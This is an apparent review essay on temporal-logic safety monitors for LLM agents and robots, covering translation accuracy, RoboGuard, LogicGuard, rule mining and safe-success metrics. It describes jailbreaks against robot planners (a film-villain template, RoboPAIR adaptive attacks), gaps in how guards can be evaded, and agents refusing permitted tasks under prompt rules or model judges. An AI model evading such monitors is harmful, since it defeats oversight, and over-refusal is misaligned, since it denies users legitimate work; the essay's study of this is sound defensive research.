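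Stronger models have come out since these tests, so current scores are probably higher, though newer models don't always write formulas more accurately. In the household safety test SENTINEL, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek V3.1 matched more of the reference formulas than the newer Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 did.

### Well-formed and wrong

*NeuroNL2LTL* (Quansah and Bonnah, 2026) reports the lowest scores. Its dataset has 218,871 requirements from thirteen fields, including aerospace, medical devices and finance, with a tenth kept for testing. Each requirement comes with definitions such as "p: lane departure detected", and the translator has to match each phrase to the right letter.

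In their system, a fine-tuned model with three billion parameters writes a restricted English in which every phrase corresponds to one operator, and an ordinary program converts this to an LTL formula. The last stage of training rewarded output that the program could convert and that was neither contradictory nor trivial. These rewards don't depend on whether the formula matches the requirement, yet this stage raised the share of equivalent formulas from 18.2% to 27.8%. With five examples in the prompt, GPT-4o scored 14.7% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 15.4%. Both date from 2024, so the comparison is weak evidence about current models.

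The more lasting result is that the checks missed most errors. Of the system's outputs, 93.7% were well formed and 86.2% were also neither contradictory nor trivial, but only 27.8% were correct. So about two-thirds of the formulas that passed the checks were wrong. Quansah and Bonnah report that the checks caught 28.4% of errors, but their pass rate implies a figure closer to 19%.

They examined 100 of these undetected errors by hand:

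- In 41, an operator applied to the wrong part of the formula, as when (p U q) → r replaces p U (q → r).
- In 28, the model had confused similar operators, most often weak until and until.
- In 17, a proposition was wrong, missing or invented.
- Nine were failures to match the requirement to its definitions, and five were something else.

The general-purpose models also tended to use proposition names that weren't in the definitions. This is easy to fix, because a program can check each name against the definitions, but that check won't detect a defined name used for the wrong thing.

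### Real requirements, judged by hand

Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, reported much higher scores on a different kind of test. They took 15 requirements from real software documents and had six models translate each one five times, with the models inventing their own propositions. They judged all 450 formulas by hand. On a single attempt, GPT 5.2 was right 83% of the time, Gemini 3 Pro Preview 81%, Claude Opus 4.5 75% and GPT 5-mini 63%. Because the test had only 15 requirements, each one accounts for almost seven percentage points of a model's score.

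Most requirements were easy for every model, and two were hard for nearly all of them. One permitted a manual override except under two special conditions. Call these e and h, let a mean that an automatic mode is on, and let p mean that the override is permitted. GPT 5-mini wrote:

G((a ∧ ¬e ∧ ¬h) → X p)

This requires the override to be available when neither condition holds, but it doesn't forbid the override when either one does, as the requirement intended. A formula such as G((e ∨ h) → ¬p) would. Only 17% of attempts at this requirement were correct. This kind of mistake is worrying in a safety layer because people state many prohibitions as "allowed except when".

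The other requirement specified who may talk on a call and who may only listen. Models tended to formalize only one half of it. Across the test, missing content was the most common fault, with 32 cases, followed by badly formulated propositions, with 29. For example, models packed several conditions into one proposition, or made separate propositions for "connection successful" and "connection unsuccessful". A monitor would treat the latter two as unrelated, so both could be true at once.

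### Why the scores disagree

| Test | Formulas | Propositions | Counted as correct if | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quansah and Bonnah | requirements from 13 fields | letters with definitions | equivalent | 27.8% |
| Bayat and colleagues, vehicle | random, fitted to a map | coloured regions | equivalent | 48.4% |
| Bayat and colleagues, abstract | random | named in the sentence | equivalent | 69.0% |
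| Bayat and colleagues, VLTL | 42 simpler formulas | named in the sentence | equivalent | 76.2% |
| Newcomb and Ochoa | 15 real requirements | invented by the model | a person approves | 83% |

Much of the spread comes from the propositions. When Bayat and colleagues replaced placeholders like "prop_1" with regions on a map, Claude Opus 4.7 fell from about 68% to 48%. Part of that drop probably comes from strange instructions. One of the examples for rewording them is that if the robot is in the green region, "it must always stay in the yellow region". When Quansah and Bonnah withheld the definitions of the propositions, their system fell from 27.8% to 19.3%. Newcomb and Ochoa's models didn't have to match instructions to given propositions because they made up their own, but somebody would then have to connect those to real sensors or tool calls.

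The variety of formulas also affects accuracy. VLTL has only 43 formulas, and its makers report accuracies of about 95–100%. Bayat and colleagues got 62–76% on VLTL's requirements, so accuracy depends heavily on the set-up even within one benchmark.

A model's measured accuracy can depend as much on how the tester compares formulas as on the model itself. The crudest method compares them as text, so it would mark ¬F phone wrong if the reference is G ¬phone, even though the two are equivalent. Newcomb and Ochoa's results show how misleading this can be. GPT 5.2 was the most accurate model on a single attempt but the least consistent. Only 37% of pairs of its answers to the same requirement had the same structure, partly because it wrote equivalent formulas in different ways.

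Even the equivalence tests can miss errors that matter in a monitor. Bayat et al. and Quansah and Bonnah both use infinite traces, on which X stop and ¬X ¬stop mean the same thing. On a finite trace, the two formulas differ at the last step. A translation of the spill rule could therefore pass either benchmark and still wrongly forbid or wrongly allow the robot to end its session on a spill.

### Translating the formula back

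Since no program knows what the author meant, the remaining safeguards mostly involve asking, and try to make the question easy to answer.

Back-translation turns a formula into English so that someone who can't read LTL can check it. Bayat and colleagues do this with a program that uses fixed phrases, and the user must approve its translation before the system builds a controller. A language model adds an explanation, but the user's approval applies only to the program's version. This is a sensible precaution because a language model might describe what the user wanted instead of what the formula means.

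Fixed phrases can still hide the most common trap, which is that φ U ψ also requires ψ to hold eventually. The program renders φ U ψ as "φ holds until ψ holds", so the pie formula would read roughly "the pie is not picked up until the fish is in the freezer", and almost anyone would approve that. The phrase should end with something like "and the fish does go into the freezer at some point". Bayat and colleagues leave the effect of user approval to future work, so it isn't clear how many errors their method catches.

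Concrete traces would probably help people check their formulas. Several participants in *Little Tricky Logic* claimed that G(red → X ¬red ∧ X X red) makes the red light blink forever, although a light that never comes on also satisfies it. Greenman and colleagues suspect confirmation bias, and think participants might have avoided the mistake if they had been required to give one trace that satisfies the formula and one that doesn't. The follow-up study recommends that tools show such traces, list the trace lengths a formula accepts, and warn about suspicious combinations, such as a G directly inside a U.

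### Voting and knowing when to ask

A system can also ask the model for a formula several times. SELP, the planner that masks forbidden tokens, samples many formulas for each command, groups the equivalent ones and picks a formula from the largest group. If five attempts at the phone rule give G ¬phone, ¬F phone, G ¬phone, F ¬phone and ¬phone, the first three are equivalent, so SELP picks one of them. Comparing the formulas as text would match only the two copies of G ¬phone.

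Voting across a model's repeated attempts removes random errors but not errors that most of the attempts share. In Newcomb and Ochoa's test, the success rates for the override requirement imply that one model got it right in four of five attempts, another in one, and the other four in none. A vote would have corrected the first model's one error but left the other five models with a wrong answer.

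When the vote is split, a program can compare the candidates with an inclusion check, which tests whether every trace that satisfies one formula also satisfies the other. Every trace that satisfies the U version of the pie rule also satisfies the W version, but not the reverse. The program can produce a trace that satisfies only the W version, in which the robot touches neither the pie nor the fish. It can then ask the user, "Is this allowed?", which the user can answer without knowing any logic. This works only if both versions are among the candidates, so it might help to generate the W version of every U formula automatically.

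Bayat and colleagues mention a translator, *ConformalNL2LTL* (2025), that uses a statistical method called conformal prediction to decide when to ask a person for help. In its basic form, the method needs a set of sentences whose correct formulas are known. With 99 such sentences, the designer scores how low a probability the model assigns to each correct formula, sorts the scores from lowest to highest, and takes the 95th as a threshold. For a new sentence, the system keeps every formula that scores at or below the threshold. The correct formula will be among them at least 95% of the time. If only one formula remains, the system uses it, and otherwise it asks a person.

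The 95% holds only if the new sentences resemble the old ones, which is doubtful when a robot moves from a hospital to a kitchen. It also applies to each sentence separately, so for ten independent rules, the chance that all ten sets contain the correct formula could be as low as 60%.

### Expert review

Yang and colleagues have an expert approve every formula. Without this step, their system broke more rules and finished fewer tasks. They justify the step by citing Greenman and colleagues' finding that LTL is easier to read than to write. The finding is solid, but 15% of the researchers' readings were still wrong.

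As a rough illustration of how much review helps, suppose a model mistranslates one rule in ten and a reviewer misses 15% of the mistakes. About 1.5% of approved formulas would be wrong. A set of ten rules would then be entirely correct about 86% of the time, compared with 35% without review. Reviewers could miss more mistakes in practice, because checking a plausible formula next to its source sentence is a different task from describing a formula without that sentence, and they can easily read the expected meaning into the formula.

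### Machine-written rules for Agent-C

Giving authors a simpler language can also reduce errors. Agent-C's predicate *Before* never obliges the agent to make a call, so an author who uses it can't require one by accident, as they could with *until*. Agent-C's rules also refer to tools by name, which removes much of the grounding problem.

Kamath and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write Agent-C rules from the English policy for the simulated shop. The rules differed from the hand-written ones, mainly because Claude added checks that the hand-written set already covered under other tools. With Qwen3-8B as the agent, both sets prevented every violation, and the agent completed the same share of tasks with each.

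This is encouraging, and it is closer to what a company cares about than an equivalence score. But it is a weaker test, because two sets of rules can give identical results on 115 tasks and still differ on a case that none of those tasks contains. The comparison also covered only one agent model, one business and ordinary customers. Kamath and colleagues don't report how the machine-written rules did on their 17 tasks in which the customer tries to get something forbidden, where a missing condition would be most likely to matter.

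## Can the rules be fitted to a new environment automatically?

Usually only the temporal pattern, one of the four parts of a specification, stays the same in a new building or business. Since 2025, researchers have tried to use language models for much of the work of adapting the other parts. Some systems derive formulas from a map of the robot's surroundings. Others learn them from the agent's past runs or extract them from recordings and policy documents. People still write part of the specification in all of these systems.

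### Rules from the robot's map

*Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) presents RoboGuard, a guard for robots that build a map as they drive. People write the rules once, in English, without naming any particular object. The three rules in the main experiments were to respect privacy, not physically harm anyone, and avoid hazardous areas. A language model then turns the rules into LTL formulas for whatever is on the map.

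The map is a graph whose nodes are regions and objects. Its edges show which regions the robot can drive between and from which region it can reach each object. RoboGuard's propositions combine the robot's actions with these nodes. For example, if the only action is *goto* and the only nodes are two regions, the propositions are goto(region_1) and goto(region_2). The set of propositions grows with the map, so nobody has to write it by hand. Labelling a proposed plan is also easy, because goto(region_1) is true at exactly the steps where the plan includes that action.

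A check has four steps:

1. A language model receives the rules, the list of actions and the map. Ravichandran and colleagues call it the "root-of-trust" model. It never receives the user's request.
2. It reasons through each rule in writing and outputs formulas. If a person is standing in region_2, the rule against harm might become G ¬goto(region_2).
3. A program joins the formulas with "and" and compiles the result, φ_safe, into an automaton.
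4. The automaton reads the planner's proposed actions. If it ends in an accepting state, the plan goes ahead.

Ravichandran and colleagues describe the last stage as following the proposed plan as closely as the rules allow, but their printed algorithm is cruder and returns either the whole plan or φ_safe alone. If one step in a ten-step plan is forbidden, the algorithm also discards the nine harmless steps. If φ_safe contains only prohibitions, the robot can satisfy it by doing nothing.

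Keeping the user's request away from the guard is the best idea in the design. Jailbreaks are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training, for example by claiming that the robot is playing a villain in a film. Such a story may work on the planner, but it never reaches the model that writes the formulas, so the attacker has to find a harmful plan that the formulas allow.

The researchers tested seven kinds of harmful behaviour, including blocking an emergency exit and driving into a person. They worded each one ten ways and ran every wording in three kinds of simulated environment, for 210 runs per attack. GPT-4o was both the planner and the guard. RoboPAIR, the strongest attack, uses a language model to rewrite a harmful request until the planner accepts it.

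| Attack | Succeeded without guard | Succeeded with RoboGuard |
|---|---|---|
| plain request | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| film-villain template | 82.3% | 0.9% |
| RoboPAIR, prepared against the unguarded robot | 92.3% | 2.3% |
| RoboPAIR, attacker learns the guard's decisions | not applicable | 2.5% |
| the same, plus the map | not applicable | 2.9% |
| the same, plus the guard's formulas and reasoning | not applicable | 3.8% |
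| RoboPAIR, full access | not applicable | 5.2% |

All ten harmless requests still succeeded with the guard on, though most were as easy as "Inspect the plant." On a real wheeled robot, all 35 of RoboPAIR's harmful requests succeeded without the guard and none succeeded with it. That is a good result, but a guard that missed 2.3% of attacks would have about a 44% chance of stopping all 35.

In one of the real runs, the rules adapted as the robot explored. The attacker wanted the robot to hit a person, but the map had no people on it, so the guard produced no constraint and let the robot explore. Once the robot had found someone, the guard generated a formula that kept the robot away from that person.

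Because the automaton enforces φ_safe exactly, Ravichandran and colleagues trace the remaining failures to missing or unsuitable formulas. In some scenes, for example, the model had to recognize that a hammer can be a weapon as well as a tool. Removing the model's written reasoning raised RoboPAIR's success rate in the office building from 4.3% to 12.8%, and to 25.7% when the model also sampled its answers more randomly. The model was GPT-4o, which is old, and a current one would probably miss fewer dangers.

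Each check took one model call and about 4,300 tokens, compared with 15 calls and 20,000 to 53,000 tokens for an adaptive attack. This comparison somewhat overstates the guard's advantage, because an attacker can reuse a prompt that works, while the robot needs a new check whenever its plan or map changes.

### What people still write for RoboGuard

The English rules don't suit every environment. For a disaster-response robot, the researchers dropped the privacy rule, since the robot has to look for victims, and added one against obstructing first responders. For a construction robot, they dropped the rule about hazardous areas, because the robot has to inspect them. With the disaster rules, RoboPAIR's success rate fell from 97.5% to 2.5%, so the method still worked after the change, but a person had to decide which rules to change.

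People also wrote a long prompt for the guard, with hints about reading the map and forming constraints. For rules against blocking a region a, it suggests this pattern:

G(goto(a) → F ¬goto(a))

On a finite plan, this formula requires only that the last action isn't goto(a). A robot that drives to an emergency exit and then answers a question satisfies the formula while still blocking the exit. The designer needs a proposition for the robot's location, because goto(a) records only which action the robot takes.

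Routes raise a similar problem. The *goto* function finds its own route, so a ban on goto(region_3) doesn't by itself stop the robot from crossing region_3 on the way to region_4. The Safety Chip handled this by adding every place the robot passed through to the trace.

RoboGuard also depends on an accurate map, as Ravichandran and colleagues acknowledge. If the camera misses a person, the map has no node for RoboGuard to attach a rule to.

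### Rules from the agent's own mistakes

RoboGuard adapts rules that people have already thought of. *LogicGuard* looks for new ones. Gokhale, Srivastava and Bullo pair a planner, GPT-4.1, with a second model, o3-mini, which they call the critic. The critic reads the record of a finished run and proposes formulas of the form G(state → X action), where the first part describes a situation and the second allows or forbids an action. One of its rules for the video game Minecraft is:

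G(has_wooden_pickaxe → X ¬craft_wooden_pickaxe)

From then on, the monitor blocks the agent from making a second wooden pickaxe. The critic finds such rules by looking for error messages from the environment and for actions that achieved nothing. It also reviews states in which the existing rules blocked every useful action, and can relax those rules.

The critic may use a condition only if it held at some point in the recorded run. This ties each rule to evidence, but it means the agent has to get into a situation before it can learn a rule about it. That is acceptable in a game, but not for a hospital robot learning rules about ventilators.

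Gokhale and colleagues prove that the critic can learn at most N rules from a run of N states, each followed by an action, if every state must keep at least one permitted action. They argue that the run supplies at most N conditions, and that a rule can either require or forbid the recorded action but not both. The household runs below ended after at most 40 actions, so each could add at most 40 rules, however many states the house has.

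The first step of the argument holds only if each condition picks out a single state. Suppose a run has one state, in which the agent holds a pickaxe and a torch, and one action, digging. The critic could write one rule that forbids digging whenever the agent holds a pickaxe and another that forbids it whenever the agent holds a torch, which makes two rules from a run with N = 1. The bound would hold if every condition described its state completely, but then each rule would apply only in the exact state that produced it. The pickaxe rule is useful because it also applies in many other states.

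On 100 simulated household tasks, a planner called Inner Monologue completed 47 alone and 72 with *LogicGuard*'s critic. The critic ran only on failed tasks, for up to two rounds, so the score could only go up. Some of the 25 extra successes may come from trying again, although the models' low randomness setting makes that less likely. The test also measured whether rules help on the task that produced them, so it doesn't show whether rules learned in one kitchen work in another.

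In Minecraft, the agent started with nothing and had to find a diamond, which requires a wooden, a stone and an iron tool along the way. SayCan, the second planner, weighs the language model's rating of each action's usefulness against the action's feasibility.

| Planner | Runs that found a diamond | Average number of actions |
|---|---|---|
| SayCan | 0 of 5 | none finished |
| SayCan with *LogicGuard* | 5 of 5 | 45.4 |
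| Inner Monologue | 4 of 5 | 45.5 |
| Inner Monologue with *LogicGuard* | 5 of 5 | 35.8 |

SayCan alone never even made a wooden tool, because it kept choosing to explore. The learned rules blocked exploration until the agent had the right tools. For Inner Monologue, the share of failed actions fell from 23% to 4.5%. These results are somewhat tentative because each row of the table covers only five runs.

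These gains also depend on human work. The researchers wrote the Minecraft propositions by hand to fit the task. In the household tests, they described the goals by hand, and a program generated the other propositions from the objects, states and actions it detected. Gokhale and colleagues say weak propositions were the most common cause of *LogicGuard*'s failures in the household tests. In one example, a robot must put four plates into four boxes so that no box is empty. There are 24 ways to do this, and because each pairing of plate and box has its own proposition, the critic has to cover all 24 in one formula. A person could have added the proposition "every box has a plate".

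*LogicGuard* also deletes any rule that blocks the planner more than a set number of times, so that the agent can try something else. This is sensible for a rule about pickaxes, since a rule that constantly blocks the planner is probably a bad one. But if the hospital robot's badge rule could be deleted this way, a planner could get into the ward just by trying often enough, so safety rules would have to be exempt.

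### Mining rules from recordings

Specification mining, which is older than language-model agents, learns specifications from records of how a system ran. A simple miner fills in the blanks of a known pattern in every possible way and keeps the formulas that fit the records.

Suppose a miner tries the ordering pattern ¬p W q on the hospital robot. Six propositions give 6 × 5 = 30 candidates. In the safe run from the first section, the robot picked up antibiotics, scanned its badge, entered the ward as a spill appeared, stopped, and delivered. Sixteen candidates hold on this run, including the badge rule and ¬deliver W spill, which forbids delivering any medicine until something has spilled.

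A recording of an unsafe run helps narrow down the formulas. Suppose that in another run the robot picked up the antibiotics, entered without scanning and delivered them. Only five of the sixteen formulas reject this run, and a further safe run, in which nothing spilled, eliminates three of those five.

| Candidate | Fits the safe run with a spill | Rejects the unsafe run | Fits the safe run without a spill |
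|---|---|---|---|
| ¬ward W badge | yes | yes | yes |
| ¬deliver W badge | yes | yes | yes |
| ¬ward W spill | yes | yes | no |
| ¬deliver W spill | yes | yes | no |
| ¬deliver W stop | yes | yes | no |

Two candidate rules remain. The second would stop the robot from handing medicine to a nurse in the corridor without scanning first, and the miner would rule it out only if given a recording of such a delivery marked as safe. Wrong labels do more damage than missing recordings. If someone marks a run as safe although the robot followed a visitor into the ward without scanning, the miner will discard the badge rule.

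Several 2026 systems apply mining to language-model agents, and they differ mainly in which recordings they need. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) builds small finite-state machines from positive examples alone and uses them to predict failures and stop runs early. *ATLAS* (2026) uses a language model to sort raw actions and observations into categories, then learns a machine with probabilities on its transitions. These machines describe what an agent usually does, so they can flag an unusual run, but how common a behavior is doesn't show whether it is safe.

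*Learning Correct Behavior from Examples* (2026) tries to separate required steps from optional ones using only two to ten recordings. It uses the compiler-design concept of a dominator, a step that every route to a given point passes through. In the two safe runs above, scanning the badge and picking up a medicine would both count as required, while stopping for a spill would not. Counting the medicine step as required would be a mistake, because no rule requires a robot to carry a medicine into the ward. Older methods that build a machine by querying the system would avoid some mistakes of this kind, but they can need thousands of queries, which is impractical with an agent working on live software.

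Failures give more direct evidence about what to forbid. *AgentGuard* (2026) derives conditional rules for coding agents from reviewed failures. *AutoSpec* (2026) starts from rules already in use and revises them when their results differ from people's "safe" and "unsafe" labels. It searches for the few predicates that separate the misjudged runs from the others, then uses them to edit the rule. Its rules reached F1 scores (which combine precision and recall) of 0.98 for agents that execute code and 0.93 for embodied agents. Revising existing rules is probably a better use of mining than starting from nothing, because a person can compare each edit with the old rule.

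Most miners work only with yes-or-no facts, so they can't learn rules such as the requirement that a refund go to the card used for the purchase. *Mining Beyond the Bools* (2026) extends mining to traces with other types of data and to rules about how values change.

### When the test contains the answers

Mined rules can look good when tested on the material they were mined from, as results from Xiao and colleagues show. They wrote their original ContrAgent rules for AgentDojo without any knowledge of the attacks, and 5.3% of attacks still succeeded. They then mined a second set of rules from recordings of the attacks, which contained the attackers' addresses, the unsafe actions and the injected text. With the mined rules, the share of successful attacks fell to 1.7%, and wrongly blocked tasks fell from 0.8% to 0.3%. On GPT-4o under the main attack, 11.1% of attacks succeeded with the first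 set and 0.79% with the mined set.

Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that they tested the mined rules on the same attacks they used to mine them, and they treat the result as a diagnostic. A rule that blocks messages to a known attacker's address will stop every recorded message to that address, but the next attacker can use a different one. The 5.3% is therefore the figure to compare with other defences, though the rules behind it also drew on the benchmark's reference solutions.

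### Rules from policy documents

Companies often have written policies before they have any recordings. *ShieldAgent* (Chen, Kang and Li, 2025) uses GPT-4o to turn these policies into rules for agents that operate websites. The model first extracts each policy with its definitions, scope and source reference, then writes an LTL rule and the predicates it needs. One example is ¬is_user_authorized → ¬delete_data, which forbids deleting data without authorization.

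GPT-4o then revises the rules in two alternating stages. In the first, it checks formulas against the original text and corrects them, splits compound rules, and replaces vague predicates with ones that a program or model can check. In the second, it merges duplicates. Review by human experts is optional.

Since some of the rules may still be wrong, Chen and colleagues don't enforce them absolutely. They give each rule r a weight θᵣ, learned from examples of safe and unsafe actions, and compute:

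P(action | state) ∝ exp(Σ θᵣ · [r holds])

The bracket is 1 if the rule holds and 0 if it doesn't. The system allows the action if the probability of taking it minus the probability of not taking it is at least a threshold ε.

Suppose an action breaks one rule and affects no others. If the rule has weight 2, the two probabilities are 0.12 and 0.88, a difference of −0.76. If it has weight 0.1, they are about 0.475 and 0.525, a difference of −0.05. With ε = −0.1, the system blocks the first action and allows the second, although both break a rule. This limits the harm from badly extracted rules, but it removes the monitor's guarantee, because the system can also allow an action that breaks a correct rule with a low weight.

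Chen and colleagues tested the system on 3,110 recorded runs, half of them safe. It classified about 91% correctly and wrongly flagged 4.8% of the safe ones. GPT-4o with the full policy in its prompt classified about 75% correctly. To produce the unsafe runs, the researchers attacked an agent until it broke at least one extracted policy, and human annotators checked the labels. The benchmark therefore measures how well a guard applies the extracted policies. If the extraction had missed a clause of the original document, the benchmark would have no run designed to break that clause.

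With *ShieldAgent* giving feedback at each step, the share of successfully completed tasks that also followed the policy rose from 67.9% to 80.5% on a map site. On GitLab, a site for managing code, it rose from 22.8% to 50.7%, so about half of the completed tasks there still broke a policy.

Automatically extracted rules can also go wrong because definitions of "until" differ. The paper's definition, unlike the standard LTL one, requires φ still to hold at the step where ψ first becomes true. Under the paper's definition, ¬ward U badge would forbid the hospital robot from scanning and entering in the same step. If a model writes rules using one definition and a program checks them using the other, the program will enforce even a faithful translation wrongly.

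Newer systems leave less for the model to write. *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026) has the model fill in a small template, which an ordinary compiler turns into the policy. *NOMOS* (2026) checks extracted rules before they start controlling an agent's tool calls. Such checks can find faulty rules but may miss most of them. In Text2NGAC, an earlier system for access-control policies, five tests caught only 9.2% of the errors that developers planted in correct policies. Another system, described in *NOMOS*, regenerates its code until it passes tests based on a language model's own examples of allowed and forbidden behaviour. If the model misreads the policy, the code and the tests may share the mistake.

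### What becomes of the guarantee

A machine-written rule is enforced as exactly as a human-written one. *LEANGUARD* (2026) even has a computer-checked proof that its procedure for admitting tool calls agrees with the temporal-logic meaning of its rules. But a machine-written rule may not match what people wanted.

Let φ* be the rule that the designer intends and φ the one that the machine writes. A monitor that enforces φ also enforces φ* if every trace that satisfies φ satisfies φ*. If labels are correct, no action bypasses the monitor and a safe action is always available, then:

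P(a run breaks φ*) ≤ P(some trace satisfies φ but not φ*)

The right-hand side is the chance that the machine's rule has a gap. This chance can be large, since Dantas and colleagues cite a benchmark where only 25–34% of translations into a planning language were semantically correct. The left-hand side is usually smaller, because a gap does no harm until a run reaches it. Rules that are too strict don't count towards either side, but they can stop the agent from finishing its task.

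A company that extracts a library of rules from its policies takes this risk once, and a reviewer can check the library before anyone uses it. Xiao and colleagues had people inspect all their libraries and left the correctness of fully automatic formalization to future work. RoboGuard takes the risk again whenever the map changes, because it writes new formulas that nobody can review in time. If each map independently had a 2% chance of producing a formula with a dangerous gap, a robot that worked through 35 maps would have about an even chance of meeting at least one.

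Attackers make the average even less informative. RoboGuard's formulas depend on the rules, the actions and the map, not on the user's request. If the formulas omit the hammer, they will probably keep omitting it until the map changes, and every attack that uses the hammer can succeed. The researchers instructed their own attacking model to look for parts of the map that the guard hadn't flagged. A 2.3% success rate over many randomized scenes therefore doesn't mean that each attempt in a particular hospital has a 2.3% chance of success.

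A simple way to keep part of the guarantee exact is to have people write the most important formulas by hand and let the machine only add to them. Any trace that satisfies φ_hand ∧ φ_machine also satisfies φ_hand, so a bad machine-written rule can't permit anything the hand-written rules forbid. It can still block useful actions or leave the agent with no permitted action. *LogicGuard* handles the second problem suitably by falling back on a minimal set of hand-written rules. The arrangement fails if the system can delete the hand-written formulas after repeated violations or give them low weights.

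A hospital could write the badge rule this way and let a model add rules about wet floors and visitors as the robot finds them. The badge rule would keep its full guarantee, and the added rules would cover some dangers nobody had listed.

Revisions to existing rules need more care, because they can loosen a rule as well as tighten it. In *VEPA* (2026), a language model proposes changes, which must pass deterministic checks and a replay of earlier runs. Replay can catch a change that breaks something in those runs, but not one that allows a new kind of harm. For LTL rules, the inclusion check that can settle a split vote between translations could also show that a change only tightens the rule, so a person would have to judge only the changes that loosen it.

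## What does the layer cost in finished tasks, and how does it compare with other safeguards?

A monitor can make every run safe by blocking everything, so its safety record means little unless we also know how many tasks the agent still finishes. The *safe success rate* (SSR) combines the two. It is the share of tasks that the agent finishes correctly without breaking a rule:

SSR = (1/n) · Σ Rᵢ(1 − Vᵢ)

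Here n is the number of tasks, Rᵢ is 1 if the agent finished task i correctly and 0 otherwise, and Vᵢ is 1 if it broke at least one rule during the task and 0 otherwise. Dantas and colleagues use this as their main measure of how well enforcement works. *SkillHarness* (2026) uses the same measure for agents that operate computers and calls it "Completion under Policy".

A high completion rate can hide many unsafe runs. In *AgentS4D* (2026), a benchmark of risks to office agents, 93.7% of runs completed their task, but only about 27.5% of all runs completed it safely, while 66.2% did so unsafely. Following the rules doesn't guarantee good overall performance either. In *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), the model that followed the rules most often, on 95.2% of the tasks that had rules, ranked only 14th overall.

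Blocking more unsafe actions can leave the safe success rate exactly where it was. Suppose the hospital robot attempts 100 deliveries, and each unsafe delivery contains one unsafe action. These counts are invented:

| Outcome | No monitor | Blocks half of unsafe actions | Blocks all of them | Blocks all, and the robot recovers half the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| finished safely | 40 | 40 | 40 | 55 |
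| finished unsafely | 30 | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| not finished | 30 | 45 | 60 | 45 |
| safe success rate | 40% | 40% | 40% | 55% |

In the middle two columns, the robot gives up whenever the monitor blocks it, so unsafe successes turn into failures. The hospital is safer, but the rate of acceptable deliveries does not rise. It would rise only if the robot found a permitted way to finish, and it would fall if the monitor stopped runs that would have been safe, for example because a formula is too strict or a label is wrong.

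### The verifier tax

Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier Tax*, measured this on 2,970 simulated customer-service conversations from τ-bench, the airline and retail benchmark that the Agent-C researchers also used. They tested two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, in three set-ups:

- the model alone
- the model with a planning step and a verifier that checks each proposed action
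- the same, with the company's rules written into the verifier's prompt

The verifier was the same language model with a different prompt, not a logic monitor. It explained each rejection and allowed up to three attempts per turn. After a third rejection, the system carried out the last proposal anyway, which an LTL monitor would never do. This happened in only 28 runs.

On retail tasks, the verifier blocked 94.1% of the rule-breaking actions that GPT-OSS-20B proposed. But the agents safely finished at most 5.3% of tasks in any combination of model, set-up and business, and fewer than 5% in all but one. The table compares the model alone with the set-up whose verifier had the rules.

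| Model and tasks | Alone: finished | Alone: finished safely | With verifier: finished | With verifier: finished safely | Tokens used, compared with model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 0.0% | 23.3% | 0.0% | 2.8 times |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% | 0.0% | 21.5% | 0.6% | 2.6 times |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 0.7% | 25.3% | 4.7% | 2.2 times |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% | 2.6% | 5.5% | 2.9% | 2.0 times |

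Agents turned to other unsafe routes, and the verifier couldn't reliably check the most common kind of violation, which made up over 93% of GPT-OSS-20B's violations on retail tasks. The 94.1% figure probably excludes this kind, because about 97% of the model's successful retail runs still contained a violation with the verifier in place.

The safe success rate (SSR) was already close to zero without the verifier, and it stayed the same or rose slightly with it. The table therefore doesn't support Dantas and colleagues' summary that "Enforcement reduces SSR". The "tax" that Sah and colleagues measured was mostly computation. Rejections also had only a modest effect on completion. Runs with a rejection but no tool error succeeded 18.7% of the time, compared with 21.3% for runs with neither, though most of these successes were unsafe.

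### Four safeguards on the same tasks

Xiao and colleagues got a much better result with compiled rules. They tested ContrAgent on SOPBench's seven customer-service domains, where each task comes with a written procedure. The agent was Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the test used 40 tasks per domain and three trials. They compared ContrAgent with no rules, with the procedure in the prompt, and with a second language model that judged each call against the procedure.

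In each cell below, the first number is success, the percentage of permitted tasks that the agent finished. The second is safety, the percentage of forbidden tasks that it didn't carry out. Because the two come from different tasks, they can't be combined into a safe success rate.

| Domain | No rules | Compiled rules | Rules in prompt | Model judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bank | 70 / 65 | 70 / 100 | 58 / 100 | 42 / 100 |
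| vehicle licensing | 100 / 60 | 100 / 100 | 72 / 98 | 20 / 100 |
| healthcare | 90 / 48 | 83 / 100 | 52 / 95 | 20 / 100 |
| hotel | 100 / 0 | 100 / 100 | 30 / 98 | 15 / 100 |
| library | 80 / 25 | 80 / 100 | 48 / 95 | 22 / 98 |
| university | 100 / 8 | 100 / 83 | 92 / 82 | 33 / 88 |
| online market | 100 / 20 | 100 / 100 | 92 / 90 | 15 / 98 |
| mean | 91 / 32 | 90 / 98 | 64 / 94 | 24 / 98 |
| median time per task | 1.96 s | 0.135 s more | 0.905 s more | 1.34 s more |

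The prompt and the judge made the agent almost as safe as the compiled rules did, but they also stopped a lot of permitted work. With the procedure in its prompt, the agent refused tasks that the procedure allowed. The judge blocked even more, and the agent finished only about a quarter of permitted tasks. A rate that low suggests the judge was badly tuned, so a better prompt or a stronger model might let the agent finish more of them.

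The differences grew with the number of constraints in a task's procedure:

| Constraints | No rules | Compiled rules | Rules in prompt | Model judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 93 / 79 | 78 / 100 | 87 / 100 | 68 / 100 |
| 3–4 | 82 / 44 | 77 / 100 | 62 / 98 | 26 / 98 |
| 5–6 | 84 / 29 | 86 / 100 | 73 / 83 | 12 / 100 |
| 7–9 | 90 / 10 | 83 / 92 | 48 / 90 | 12 / 100 |
| 10 or more | 100 / 0 | 100 / 100 | 18 / 84 | 6 / 96 |

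The averages obscure a drop in success in the first row. With only one or two constraints, compiled rules cut success from 93% to 78%, while the prompt kept it at 87% with the same perfect safety. The prompt therefore did better on this test for a short policy and a reasonably capable model, but with ten or more constraints, the prompt was nearly useless for permitted tasks.

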